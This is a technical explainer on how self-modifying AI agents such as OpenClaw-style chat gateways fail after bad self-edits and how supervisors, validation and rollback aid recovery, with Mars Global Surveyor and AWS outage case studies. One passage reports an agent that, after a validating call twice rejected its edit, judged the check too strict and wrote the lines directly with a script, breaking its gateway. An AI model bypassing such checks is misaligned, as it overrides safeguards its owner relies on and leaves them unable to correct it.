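# Recovering from a faulty self-modification when the recovery mechanism is part of the modified system

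## What a self-modifying agent is made of

A self-modifying agent is a program that carries out tasks by repeatedly observing, deciding and acting, and that can make lasting changes to its own code, configuration, prompts or tools. In the systems of 2025 and 2026, a large language model does the deciding and ordinary software around it does the rest. Such an agent may write itself a new tool, correct a setting or install a newer version of its own program. A mistake in one of these changes can stop the program from running. Recovery then means noticing the failure, restoring a version that worked and restarting the agent. If the agent has also changed the code that does this, recovery can fail too. Shi, Zhang and Cui (2026) write in *A Programming Paradigm for Spatiotemporal Composability*, a paper on software that swaps its own parts while it runs, that a faulty self-modification "can disable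 the very process needed to recover". Operators of spacecraft and large server fleets had the same problem before language-model agents existed.

Research agents edit their own code to get better at their tasks. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) lists several: Gödel Agent changes its own logic while it runs, SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite their own code bases, and Live-SWE-agent starts with a single command-line tool and writes more as it works. In *Self-Harness* (2026), an agent proposes edits to its own software after reviewing records of its failures. Deployed assistants also change themselves on their owners' machines. OpenClaw, an assistant that people reach through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, can update its own program and restart. Hermes Agent edits its own skills and memory, according to *MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues,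 2026). The system described in *MOSS* rewrites OpenClaw's source code.

### Model, harness, stored state and process

A language model takes in text and returns text. By itself, it cannot inspect files, run commands or keep track of a long task. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) therefore places it inside a harness, the code around the model that builds its input, runs its tools and keeps its memory. Claude Code is a well-known example. A harness may also control permissions, coordinate several sub-agents and provide the interface people use to talk to the agent.

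Stored state is what the agent keeps on disk between tasks. It includes conversation records, memory notes, credentials, configuration files and skills (files of instructions for particular tasks).

None of this does anything until the operating system runs it as a process, a running program with its own working memory. A process loads code and settings from disk, mostly when it starts, and then works from the copies in memory. When the process ends, those copies are lost but the files remain on disk. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes a single long-lived process on each machine, the gateway, which holds all the connections to messaging services. The operating system's service manager (launchd on a Mac, systemd on Linux) restarts the gateway if it dies. The model usually runs somewhere else. In freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*, the gateway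 sends the model's input to an outside provider as an ordinary network request. A broken gateway therefore leaves the model intact but cut off from the agent's files, tools and users.

Papers draw the line between harness and state in different places. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) treats memory and skills as things outside the agent that the harness reads. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses* counts the system prompt (the standing instructions that open the model's input) and the tool definitions as harness source code. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) puts memory, skills, tools and context under "assets", and the harness and workflow under "architecture". For recovery, these labels matter less than whether the process needs each piece in order to start.

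### One turn of the control loop

The control loop is the repeated cycle of observing, deciding and acting that keeps the agent working. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* writes one step of it in three lines. Let $\tau_t$ be the history of the interaction so far and $\rho$ the stored memory and skills. Then

$$c_t = \phi_H(\tau_t, \rho), \qquad y_t \sim M_\theta(\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad a_t = \psi_H(y_t, \tau_t, \rho).$$

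The harness function $\phi_H$ selects the context $c_t$ that the model will see. The model $M_\theta$, whose parameters $\theta$ stay fixed, produces an output $y_t$. A second harness function, $\psi_H$, turns that output into an action $a_t$, such as running a command or sending a message.

OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes the same cycle in detail. When a message arrives from a chat app, the gateway checks it, finds the session (the continuing conversation) it belongs to, and queues it so that each session handles one turn at a time. It loads the agent's skills and assembles the system prompt from a base text, the skills and some context files. It then calls the model with a time limit.

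The model returns either a reply in words or a request for a tool. For a tool request, the harness checks the arguments against the tool's declared format, runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This can repeat many times. Once the model produces its final answer, the harness delivers it to the chat app, and the transcript on disk records the exchange. The gateway carries out or directs every step except the model call, which happens elsewhere.

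### What the agent can change, and when the change takes effect

A coding agent that fixes a bug in its user's program has not modified itself. Zhou and colleagues distinguish such task changes from changes to the agent, which the agent must keep and use in later work. They also include training that alters the model's parameters. Most work on harnesses leaves the model frozen, though, so the parts that can change are configuration, prompts and skills, tools, harness code and the installed package as a whole.

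These changes take effect at different times because a running process keeps using whatever it has already loaded. Instructions that the harness rereads for each context reach the model on the next turn. New source code on disk does not affect a process that has already loaded the old code, unless the harness can swap code while it runs.

OpenClaw has some of that machinery. According to its *Config hot reload*, a changed setting has one of three outcomes. Some settings need no action, because the code that uses them looks up the current value each time. Others cause a hot reload, in which the gateway applies the change while running and restarts one of its subsystems if necessary. The rest, including any setting that matches no rule, require a restart of the whole gateway process. The table combines these rules with the timing for other kinds of change, which comes from OpenClaw's *Tool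 and agent permissions* and its update guide.

| What changes | When it takes effect in OpenClaw |
|---|---|
| A skill file | On the agent's next turn |
| The `settings.json` file, edited directly | In a new or reset session |
| Configuration of models, tools or scheduled jobs | While the gateway runs, with a subsystem reload for some settings |
| Configuration of the gateway's network port or authentication mode | On restart |
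| The code of a plugin (an add-on that runs inside the gateway process) | On an explicit plugin reload or a restart |
| The installed OpenClaw package | On restart |

Research agents also vary in when their changes take effect. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses*, each round of editing ends with a new version of the source code, which later runs use, whereas Gödel Agent changes its logic in the middle of a run.

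Replacing the package is the most delicate change in the table. Package managers overwrite files in place, and a gateway that is still running may try to load a file while the package is only partly replaced. When someone requests an update through the running gateway on a managed installation, the gateway starts a separate process to perform the update and exits before any files are replaced.

Cai and colleagues divide these changes differently, into text that the agent can edit (skills, prompts, memory) and harness code. They regard code as the stronger medium because an instruction works only as far as the model reads and follows it, while code takes effect regardless of the model. This also makes a wrong edit to code more dangerous. A badly worded instruction usually leaves the agent running but giving worse answers, while a syntax error in the startup code prevents it from running. Configuration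 does not fit the division well because it is text, but one wrong key can stop the gateway just as a bug can.

Another hazard is that a bad edit may not cause a failure until long after it was made. If someone saves an invalid configuration file while OpenClaw is running, the gateway skips the reload and keeps using the last settings it accepted. The bad file stays on disk, and the gateway reads it at the next restart, which could come a minute later at the agent's request or a month later after a power cut. By then, it may be hard to trace the failure to the edit.

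### A chat agent that edits its own configuration

One example is a chat agent built much as OpenClaw was in the spring of 2026. Its gateway runs day and night on a small computer in its owner's home. The gateway connects the agent to its users through their chat apps and to its model, which an outside provider hosts. All the settings are in one configuration file. The agent can edit that file and ask for a restart.

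The owner, who is travelling, messages the agent to ask it to start answering in a family group chat. The model outputs a request to edit the configuration file, and the harness makes the edit. The model then outputs a request to restart. The old gateway process ends, and a new one starts and reads the file. If the new setting is valid, the agent is soon running again and answers in the family chat.

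Suppose instead that the model has put the setting under the wrong heading. According to OpenClaw's *Configuration*, the gateway accepts only a file that fully matches its schema, the formal list of permitted keys and values, so it rejects a file with even one unknown key. Some old-style keys are corrected automatically at startup. For anything else, the new process reports the error and exits with code 78, and the owner gets no reply in the chat. *I Broke the Gateway (Twice)*, a blog post in the voice of an OpenClaw agent, recounts nearly the same sequence, including the owner removing the bad lines by hand.

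OpenClaw let its agents change their own configuration and update their own program. In May 2026, OpenClaw's *System prompt* described standing instructions with a section on self-update. That section told the model how to inspect the configuration and how to patch or replace it, and to run a program update only when the user explicitly asked. *Config RPC (programmatic updates)* documents the calls for making these changes, including one that merges a partial change into the configuration file and another that replaces the whole file. The update call also restarts the gateway, and it can carry a message that gives the agent a follow-up turn after the restart.

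The project has since narrowed that access, mainly for security. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), the agent's tool blocked changes to settings on a manually maintained list, which had not kept up with the configuration. A model manipulated by a malicious message could therefore write unsafe settings that survived a restart. From version 2026.4.23, the tool accepted changes only to a short list of permitted settings, which covered prompts, models and when the agent responds to mentions. By October 2026, the tool could no longer write configuration, though it could still restart the gateway. Agents now request other lasting changes through a separate delegation tool, and restricted runs need human approval for them. An agent with general access to the machine's files may still be able to edit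 the configuration directly, because confining its file tools to a workspace folder is optional.

### Passing and persistent faults

Whether a restart helps depends on where the cause of the failure is. Passing faults, such as a dropped connection, a busy database or memory that has slowly filled up, come from the contents of the process's memory or from a temporary condition outside it. OpenClaw handles some of these without a restart. If its database is too busy to admit a configuration reload, the gateway keeps the old settings active and retries at growing intervals, with a final attempt after a five-second wait. A restart is often enough to fix a fault inside the process, because the new process begins with empty memory.

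A persistent fault is caused by something the process reads each time it starts. The chat agent's misplaced setting, for example, makes every start fail. A process that repeatedly restarts and fails for the same reason is in a crash loop.

Self-modification tends to produce persistent faults, because a self-modification is by definition a lasting change, but the symptoms can come and go. Suppose the agent rewrites part of its harness and the new code leaks a little memory on every turn. After a restart, the gateway works for several hours and then fails again. A successful restart is therefore weak evidence that the fault was temporary.

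### Restart, rollback and repair

A restart ends the process and starts it again from whatever is on disk. It can be done without knowing what went wrong, and it leaves the agent's code and configuration unchanged. However, it loses any state held only in memory. Shi and colleagues list caches, open connections and partly finished computations, and say these take seconds to minutes to rebuild. An agent that restarted after every small change to itself would be unavailable for a noticeable part of the time and would keep interrupting its own tasks.

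Rollback restores an earlier version of code, configuration or data. A restart usually follows, so that the process loads the old version. For the OpenClaw package, rollback means installing a named older release, running the `openclaw doctor` check and restarting the gateway. For a copy built from source, it means checking out an earlier commit, building it and restarting. Rollback requires a stored version to return to, ideally one that worked before (a last-known-good version). It requires little diagnosis beyond judging that the new version is at fault. It also discards the useful part of a change along with the harmful part. In the example, the chat agent comes back but still does not answer in the family chat.

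Repair makes a further change that removes the fault and keeps the rest of the modification. In the example, that means moving the setting to its proper heading. The agent then runs again with the ability its owner wanted, but only after a person or program has worked out what was wrong. The repair is also a modification, so it can have faults of its own.

OpenClaw offers both remedies through one command, `openclaw doctor --fix`. It can correct known problems in the configuration file or restore the last-known-good copy, which the gateway saves after each successful start. According to OpenClaw's *Config validation and probes*, when the command repairs a broken direct edit, it leaves a time-stamped `clobbered` file beside the active configuration. The gateway does not restore the saved copy automatically at startup or during a hot reload. While an invalid file keeps the gateway from starting,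 the travelling owner cannot request the command by chat and has to find another way to run it on the computer at home.

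## How one bad change can stop both the agent and its repair

With the gateway down, neither the travelling owner nor the model can reach the files at home, although the model could probably spot the misplaced key in seconds. Other self-modifying agents can get stuck in the same way, for reasons that a short argument sets out:

1. Recovery from a bad change takes five steps. Something has to detect the fault, stop the faulty version, choose a version to return to, restore it and start it.
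2. In a self-modifying agent, at least one of these steps runs on code or settings that the agent can change.
3. Some changes stop that code from working.
4. So some changes leave nothing running that could undo them.

Recovery needs all five steps, so it fails if any one of them is lost. In the example, the service manager can start the gateway process, and a last-known-good copy of the configuration is safe on disk. But nothing will select that copy over the broken file, because nobody is at home to run the `doctor` command.

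The conclusion also depends on an unlisted assumption, that no other program or person can carry out the missing step. If a neighbour can get in and type the command, the agent will run again. External recovery mechanisms work by providing another program or person to carry out that step.

Two parts share fate when they are so connected that the failure of one takes down the other. *Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to a faulty edit that disables both an agent and its repair logic. The connection is tightest when the agent and its repair logic run in one process, because any change that keeps the process from starting disables both. It is looser when a repair script runs as a separate process but depends on the same configuration file, password or network connection. Most changes that break the agent will then leave the script working, but a few will break both.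 A change may also break only the script, and the agent then runs normally until an unrelated fault makes the script necessary.

A self-check can easily depend on the system it checks, so that both fail together. For example, an OpenClaw agent could use the follow-up turn after an update to test its own work and roll back if something looks wrong. But that turn takes place only if the gateway has started, so the test would miss any fault that stops the gateway.

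Even a sound repair can run into this problem. In *Gateway Restart Behavior*, the engineer Jingxiao Cai (2026) describes repairing an OpenClaw installation's damaged task records, which required taking the gateway offline. A chat session that runs through the gateway cannot supervise the repair, because the session disappears when the gateway stops. Cai recommends that the work be done by a person, or by a separate program on the same machine that records its progress on disk before it takes the gateway down.

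### Checking changes first

The agent could have tested the setting before installing it, and OpenClaw has a check that catches this particular fault. According to OpenClaw's *Config validation and checks*, the program saves a change made through its own configuration calls only if the change passes validation. The calls also reject a change that drops required fields or makes the file much shorter. If the chat agent had used one of these calls, the misplaced setting would not have been saved.

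The agent in *I Broke the Gateway (Twice)* tried to make its edit through a call that checks changes, and the call rejected the edit twice. The agent decided that the check was too strict, wrote the same lines into the file with a Python script and restarted the gateway. A check protects an agent only from changes that go through it, and an agent with general access to files can bypass the check.

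Checks also test a limited range of behaviour. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), a program outside the agent replayed earlier cases before letting a change persist. Of the 383 changes it rejected on replay, 211 had fixed the failure that prompted them but made some protected behaviour worse. A test of the original failure alone would have let all 211 through. The program checked at most two protected cases per round, so it may well have missed other damage.

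A valid setting can also become invalid later. Cai upgraded a machine that still had plugin settings in an older layout, and chose to install the new version without restarting. The old gateway kept running in memory for a while, but the code on disk was new, and its rules applied to the old settings. The failure came when the gateway had to reconcile the old code in memory, the new code on disk and the old settings.

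Checks don't rule out fatal changes, but they make them rarer, which matters a great deal because self-edits often fail. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) analysed the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine. The agent's attempts to edit itself produced a working agent 49% of the time on one coding benchmark (SWE-bench) and 75% of the time on another (Polyglot). The runs survived the failed attempts because an evaluator outside the agent tested each candidate. At the SWE-bench rate, an agent that installed every edit over itself without testing would break itself after about two edits on average.

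### Faults that leave the agent running

The evidence supports the claim that most faults are partial, but not the conclusion that the agent usually survives to fix them. *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (2026) examined bugs in the software libraries that developers use to build agents. Crashes made up 5.5% of the sample, compared with 51.4% for deep-learning frameworks, while wrong results and hangs were more common than in those frameworks. The mix may be different for edits that agents make to themselves.

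In *Gödel Agent*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran 100 trials in which an agent repeatedly rewrote its own logic to get better at a set of mathematics problems. Performance dropped temporarily in 92% of trials, and in 14% the agent finished worse than it began. Only 4% ended in an unexpected termination. When a sequence of actions failed, an error handler abandoned it and passed the error message to the next step, where the model could respond to it. Removing this self-repair mechanism lowered the final score from 64.2% to 49.4%.

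The terminations typically happened after the agent had changed its own improvement module, the part that would have made the next correction. Self-repair fixed the common faults but failed on the rare ones that damaged self-repair itself, which is consistent with the argument. A good record on partial faults is therefore poor evidence that an agent can recover from fatal ones. Gödel Agent patched its code in memory, so a restart from disk would restore the original program but lose whatever the run had learned. The chat agent can't recover this way because its bad setting is saved on disk.

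### Six kinds of failure

Faults also differ in which recovery step they disable, and a fault can disable one without any visible sign while the agent keeps running. The table shows how six kinds of failure would affect the chat agent.

| Failure | A change that could cause it | What the owner sees | What recovery loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No start | A setting goes under the wrong heading | No reply | Every step that runs in the gateway |
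| Hang | A rewritten tool waits for an answer with no time limit | No reply, though the process is still running | Detection, if it only looks for a dead process |
| Running but wrong | The agent switches to a model that mishandles tool requests | Replies, some of them bad | Detection, if it relies on the agent's own judgement |
| Recovery settings overwritten | The agent deletes old configuration copies to save space | Nothing, until the next fault | The version to return to |
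| Contact lost | The agent saves a wrong password for the chat app | No reply, though the agent is working | The owner's ability to inspect or correct it |
| Recovery makes things worse | A new script restarts the gateway whenever a reply is slow | Repeated interruptions | A stable period in which to repair anything |

A failure to start is the easiest of these failures to detect from outside, because the process is gone. If a person starts OpenClaw's gateway at a terminal and the configuration file is invalid, the gateway can offer to run the `doctor` command and then try once more to start. If the service manager starts it, the gateway prints the repair command and exits, and the message goes unread in a log. OpenClaw corrects old-style keys automatically, but not in a configuration that spans several files or was written by a newer version, so a person has to repair those.

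A hung process still exists, so a service manager that waits for it to exit will not restart it. OpenClaw processes a session's turns one at a time, so a tool call that never returns can hold up later messages in that conversation.

A fault that leaves the agent running but working badly can go unnoticed for much longer. Cai installed an OpenClaw update in 2026 that passed every check made just after the restart. Ordinary replies then began to time out, and Cai went back to the earlier version. *how i took myself offline* (2026), a post in the voice of an OpenClaw agent, describes almost eight hours in which the gateway kept running old code after an automatic update replaced the files on disk. The Discord connection raised an error about every 35 minutes, and nobody noticed. The agent can in principle repair this kind of fault because it is still running, but it has to notice the fault using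 the software it changed. For example, an agent that has damaged its memory search may have no good record of how well the search used to work.

Overwritten recovery settings produce no symptom. The chat agent, OpenClaw, updates its last-known-good copy after each successful start, so a configuration that starts correctly but is wrong in some other way can replace the good one. Restoring that copy later brings the fault back. OpenClaw guards against one version of this problem by not saving a copy in which placeholders have replaced the passwords.

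An owner who loses contact with the agent gets no reply, just as when the gateway fails to start. But here the agent may still be running scheduled jobs on the owner's files, and nobody can tell it to stop. The wrong password is a persistent fault, so a restart does not help.

A recovery action can also do harm. In *I Broke the Gateway (Twice)*, the owner ran the `doctor` command, which removed the bad key and restarted the service. The gateway ran for about three seconds, then failed with the same error. According to the agent, its session still held the bad configuration and had written it back. The owner had to stop the service completely before editing the file so that no running process could undo the edit.

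Two recovery mechanisms that would each be reasonable alone can also undo each other's work. In *how i took myself offline*, systemd restarted the gateway whenever something killed it, and the newly updated OpenClaw killed any gateway process that it took for a stale duplicate. Each restart led to another kill. The gateway restarted about 60 times in 31 minutes and re-registered its commands with Discord and Telegram each time. Telegram kept restricting the agent's access for about 20 minutes after the loop ended.

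### How small risks add up over many changes

An agent that modifies itself often will eventually make even a rare mistake. The numbers in this calculation are illustrative. The rates He reported are for candidates that an evaluator had not yet filtered, and Yin and colleagues counted whole trials, each with many possible edits, so neither source gives the failure rate of a single accepted change.

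Suppose that 1 accepted change in 500 prevents startup, and that each change carries this risk independently of the others. Write $p = 0.002$ for the risk and $N = 1{,}000$ for the number of changes. The chance of at least one such failure is

$$1 - (1-p)^N = 1 - 0.998^{1000} \approx 0.86,$$

and the expected number is $Np = 2$. Now let $q$ be the probability that recovery also fails when startup does. The expected number of permanent failures, meaning ones that last until someone steps in, is $Npq$. A single agent that nobody repairs would stop at its first permanent failure, so it helps to picture the 1,000 changes spread over many agents.

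If recovery fails whenever the agent does, $q = 1$ and both expected failures are permanent. If recovery is independent of the agent and fails 1% of the time, the expected number of permanent failures falls to 0.02, or one in every 50,000 changes.

| Assumption | Expected startup failures | Expected permanent failures | Chance of at least one permanent failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery always fails with the agent | 2 | 2 | 86% |
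| The same, but better checks let through a tenth as many bad changes | 0.2 | 0.2 | 18% |
| Recovery is separate, but 1 in 10 startup failures disables it too | 2 | 0.22 | 20% |
| Recovery is fully independent and fails 1% of the time | 2 | 0.02 | 2% |

In the third row, $q = 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.109$. The overlap accounts for 0.1 of this, so making the recovery program more reliable in other respects would barely change $q$. Under these assumptions, a designer would gain most from looking for whatever the agent and its recovery program still share.

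Real changes are not independent, because an agent that has misunderstood a configuration format may make the same mistake several times in a week. If the average failure rate stays the same, this clustering doesn't change the expected number of failures in 1,000 changes, but it makes it more likely that there will be none.

### Mars Global Surveyor, 2006

A single mistaken write to the memory of NASA's Mars Global Surveyor both caused a fault and impaired the spacecraft's response to it. Operators on Earth made the write, so this was not self-modification. Controllers lost contact with the spacecraft in November 2006, after ten years of operation. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), the preliminary report of an internal review board, traces the events back to more than a year before the loss.

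The spacecraft had redundant control systems, and operators were supposed to keep the same settings in both. One setting was the direction to point the main antenna during contingency mode, the state the craft entered after a serious fault. In September 2005, the operators updated this setting in the two systems at different times and typed the number with slightly different precision. The difference had no practical effect, but a later memory readout revealed it, and the team set out to make the two copies match.

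In June 2006 the spacecraft's operators sent the correction to the wrong memory address, damaging two unrelated parameters. This disabled the limits on how far the solar arrays could turn and corrupted the antenna direction for contingency mode. The spacecraft worked normally for five months because nothing it did in that time depended on either value.

On November 2, controllers sent a routine command to turn the solar arrays away from the Sun. With the limits gone, one array drove against its mechanical stop. The fault-protection software treated this as a jammed joint and switched to the backup drive controller. At the start of a scheduled 13-minute contact, the spacecraft reported a string of alarms, but its data also indicated that the array was now moving freely. Engineers saw no sign of immediate danger and began to investigate. Two hours later, at the next scheduled contact, the main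 receivers detected no signal.

By then the spacecraft had gone into contingency mode, which turned it so that direct sunlight fell on one of its two batteries. The battery overheated, and the power software treated the high temperature as a sign of overcharging and cut charging short on every orbit. The other battery could not carry the full load. Both were probably flat within 12 hours.

Controllers could see none of this because the corrupted setting pointed the antenna away from Earth when the craft was otherwise in the right position to communicate. Radio-science equipment recorded a signal a few hours after the alarms, but it was too weak for the main receivers, and the team didn't learn of the recording until the following week. Two other Mars orbiters began searching for the craft on November 14, and NASA ended the recovery effort on January 28, 2007.

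Four of the six kinds of failure appear here. The recovery settings were wrong for months without a symptom. The recovery action then put a battery in the sun, contact failed, and the power software kept running but misinterpreted a temperature reading. Redundant hardware did not protect against bad data, and the bad write was itself an attempt to keep the redundant systems in agreement. People outside the system could have looked for a repair, but the same write had cut off their contact with the craft. It is less clear whether they could have saved it in 12 hours with a working link, and the board's report does not claim that they could have.

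The board found that the team had followed its procedures and that the procedures could not catch these errors. It also faulted the spacecraft's design. According to a NASA press release, the programmed safety response did not ensure that the craft's orientation was safe for its temperature. The board planned to recommend reviewing non-routine changes to stored data more thoroughly before sending them, and checking whether other spacecraft could overheat in their contingency modes.

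### The AWS outage of October 2025

DynamoDB is a database service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that turns a name into network addresses. These addresses change constantly as AWS adds and removes machines, so AWS uses software to keep the DNS records up to date. On the night of October 19, 2025, this software erased the addresses for DynamoDB in AWS's Northern Virginia region and then could not restore them.

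AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a Planner, which regularly draws up plans listing the machines that each DNS name should point to, and an Enactor, which applies those plans to the live DNS records. AWS ran three independent copies of the Enactor in separate groups of data centres and gave it few dependencies, so that it could help with recovery whatever else had failed.

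The outage came from an unlucky overlap between two of these copies. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the one in place. One Enactor made this check, then hit unusual delays as it worked through its list. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a faster Enactor applied the latest of them everywhere. The fast Enactor then started a clean-up to delete plans much older than its own. At about the same moment, the slow one reached DynamoDB's main regional name and, relying on a check that was now out of date, applied its old plan over the new one. The clean-up then deleted the old plan while it was in use, removing all the addresses for the name.

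With the active plan gone, the system was in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply further updates, so the next plan could not replace the empty record, as it otherwise might have. Having three copies of the Enactor did not help because all three shared that state. The Enactor's code was intact, but as with the spacecraft, the data that the recovery software worked from was damaged.

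AWS's engineers could still access the systems they had to repair, unlike the Mars controllers, who were also skilled but had no connection to their spacecraft. The engineers identified the DNS problem within 50 minutes, and within an hour and a half they had repaired some internal tools that the outage had also affected and that they needed for the rest of the work. They restored the DNS records at 2:25 a.m., a little over two and a half hours after the failure began.

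Restoring DynamoDB did not end the disruption, because automatic recovery then overloaded the system that manages AWS's physical servers. That system had lost its leases on many servers, and it could start new virtual machines only on servers with a lease. It tried to renew all the lost leases at once, which took so long that leases timed out before the work finished, adding more attempts to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted some of the managing machines to clear their queues, and the leases were back at 5:28.

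Later that morning, health checks began to fail on new machines that had not yet received their network settings, so the load balancers, which spread traffic across machines, removed working capacity and then restored it when the next check passed. The switching overloaded the health-check system, which triggered automatic failovers that removed still more capacity. At 9:36 engineers turned off automatic failover, and the connection errors stopped.

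AWS disabled the Planner and Enactor worldwide and planned to keep them off until it had fixed the timing error and added protection against applying a wrong plan. It also began work on limiting how much capacity a load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover.

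## Supervisors that restart a process when it dies

A supervisor is a process that starts other processes and restarts them when they die. It is the simplest program that can take over part of a failed agent's recovery. It covers two of the five recovery steps, detecting the fault if it kills the process and starting the process again. It does not choose or restore an earlier version, so the process restarts with whatever code and settings are on disk. Restarting is enough to recover from many faults, but not from the misplaced setting in the chat agent's configuration.

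### Supervision trees in Erlang

Erlang, a programming language that Ericsson created for telephone exchanges, has used supervisors for decades. An Erlang program consists of many small processes, which run inside one operating-system process but keep separate memory. Some do the work and others only supervise. Erlang/OTP's *Supervisor Behaviour* explains that each supervisor starts the child processes on its list in order and stops them in reverse order. A child can be a supervisor too, so the processes form a tree.

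The programmer gives each supervisor a restart strategy, which determines which children restart when one dies. Under one-for-one, only the dead child restarts. Under one-for-all, the supervisor stops the other children and restarts the whole group. Under rest-for-one, it restarts the dead child and any that started after it, since those may depend on it. Each child also has a restart type. A supervisor always restarts a permanent child, never restarts a temporary one, and restarts a transient one only if it exited abnormally.

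To keep a process from dying and restarting forever, each supervisor allows at most $R$ restarts in any $T$ seconds, by default one in five seconds. If another restart would exceed the limit, the supervisor stops all its children and then itself. Its parent then either restarts it, with all its children, or stops as well. This escalation helps when the cause lies in something the dead process shared with its neighbours, because each level up clears more memory. *Improving Availability with Recursive Microreboots* (Candea, Cutler and Fox, 2004) proposed the same approach for internet services, restarting the smallest possible set of components first and progressively larger sets if that fails.

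### A passing fault and a bad edit in the same tree

Suppose the chat agent is an Erlang program. Its top supervisor has two children: a process that holds the chat connections and an inner supervisor whose only child runs the control loop. The inner supervisor allows three restarts in 30 seconds, the top one allows one restart in five minutes, and both use the one-for-one strategy.

In one case, the connection to the model provider drops, and the control-loop process dies one second after each start until the connection returns. In the other, the agent has saved a bad edit to the control loop's code, and the process dies one second after each start. Restarting takes almost no time.

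| Seconds | Connection down until 3.5 s | Bad edit on disk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The control loop starts | The control loop starts |
| 1, 2, 3 | It dies and restarts each time | It dies and restarts each time |
| 4 | The connection is back and the loop keeps running | A fourth death passes the inner limit, and the top supervisor restarts the inner one |
| 5, 6, 7 | Running | It dies and restarts each time |
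| 8 | Running | The inner supervisor passes its limit again, and the top supervisor stops everything |

For the first three seconds the two histories are identical, so the supervisor could not distinguish the faults by the pattern of deaths. After that, the bad edit uses up every permitted restart, and the control loop starts $(3+1)\times(1+1) = 8$ times in all. Restart limits multiply across levels of supervisors, and the Erlang/OTP documentation warns that two levels with a limit of ten each allow about 100 restarts of one broken process.

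Escalation also widens the damage. The chat connections had been working, but they went down with the top supervisor, so the agent could no longer report that it was in trouble. When an Erlang application's top supervisor exits, the application ends, and depending on its settings the entire runtime may end too. If the runtime does end, something outside it, such as a service manager or Erlang's own heart program, has to restart it.

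A temporary fault would also have shut down this tree if it had left the provider unreachable for more than eight seconds. Looser limits would let the tree survive a longer outage, but would also let a crash loop run longer. The Erlang/OTP documentation advises considering separately how many quick retries to allow and what rate of failure is tolerable for hours. A limit of five restarts in 30 seconds permits a burst of five, but only one every six seconds on average. A limit of ten restarts in one second would let a process crash ten times a second indefinitely, filling the logs until a person intervened.

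Escalation could undo a bad edit by accident. A running program can add children to a supervisor, much as an agent might add a tool or sub-agent, and these additions disappear if the supervisor dies and its parent recreates it. If the faulty process was one of them, recreating the supervisor removes it, along with the useful additions. But if the agent reloads its additions from disk, the faulty one will return.

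### Why restarting usually works

In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985), Jim Gray conjectured that most faults in production software are temporary and will clear after a restart and a second try. He called these faults Heisenbugs, and he called faults that come back every time Bohrbugs. Gray worked at Tandem Computers, whose machines ran important programs as pairs of processes so that one could take over from the other.

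The evidence for the conjecture came from the error logs of one program, the spooler, on several dozen Tandem systems. When a spooler process detected a fault, it stopped, and its partner retried the operation. Of 132 software faults, only one stopped the partner as well.

Gray's evidence came from one program from one manufacturer, but he also had a reason to expect the result. Design reviews, testing and months or years of use remove the bugs that occur every time, because those are easy to reproduce. Most of the remaining bugs appear only under rare conditions of timing, load or hardware trouble. This filtering is weaker where code changes quickly. In the late 1990s, most of the serious bugs that users reported in the Apache web server, the MySQL database and the GNOME desktop recurred whenever someone repeated the same operation. The true proportion was probably lower, since people are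 more likely to report a fault they can reproduce.

A fresh self-modification has been through little or none of this filtering. Gray argued for retrying because the program "worked a minute ago", but when an agent has just installed an edit, only the old version worked a minute ago. Gray's other figures also suggest that new code is more prone to recurring faults. About a third of the 166 system failures that customers reported to Tandem over seven months were recurring problems in new products.

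*Crash-Only Software* (Candea and Fox, 2003) proposes building internet services that stop only by crashing and start only by recovering. Components keep all important lasting data in dedicated stores such as databases, so a crash at any moment does little harm. One benefit is that the recovery code runs at every start, so ordinary use exposes bugs that could go unnoticed if the code ran only in emergencies.

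But this design preserves stored data, including any self-modification. Candea and Fox note that their proposal does not handle data errors, and a bad configuration file is a data error for a restarted gateway. Restarting clears the process's memory but keeps the file that caused the failure.

A supervisor could in principle consider how recently the process was edited. A death ten seconds after an edit is much stronger evidence of a persistent fault than a death after ten uneventful months, but the restart limits in Erlang and systemd count both the same way.

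### Inside the runtime or outside it

Erlang's supervisors run inside the program they supervise. They can restart one component almost instantly while the rest of the program keeps its memory and connections. However, they stop if the whole runtime stops, and an agent that can edit the runtime's code can edit them too.

An agent can also get stuck if it tries to restart itself through such a supervisor. The Erlang/OTP documentation advises against letting a process shut down a supervisor above it in the tree. The supervisor waits for the process to exit while the process waits for the shutdown to finish, and both may hang until a time limit expires.

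A service manager such as systemd survives the death of the agent's entire process, so it can handle the last row of the table above. Candea and Fox similarly argue for putting a component's off switch outside the component, so that the switch works even if the component's own code does not. However, a service manager restarts the whole gateway, which loses every open connection and unfinished turn.

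An inner supervisor can handle a dropped connection without disturbing the chats, and the service manager can restart the program if the inner supervisor fails. The two may not be fully separate, however, because a service manager that runs under the owner's account reads its settings from files in that account, and an agent with general file access may be able to change them.

### systemd's restart rules

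On Linux, systemd's `Restart=` setting determines which process endings trigger a restart. The default is `no`. The table follows the rules in systemd's manual.

| How the process ended | Settings that restart it |
|---|---|
| Clean exit | `always`, `on-success` |
| Exit with an error code | `always`, `on-failure` |
| Crash or forced kill | `always`, `on-failure`, `on-abnormal`, `on-abort` |
| Too slow to start, reload or stop | `always`, `on-failure`, `on-abnormal` |
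| Missed heartbeat | `always`, `on-failure`, `on-abnormal`, `on-watchdog` |
| Someone stopped it through systemd | None |

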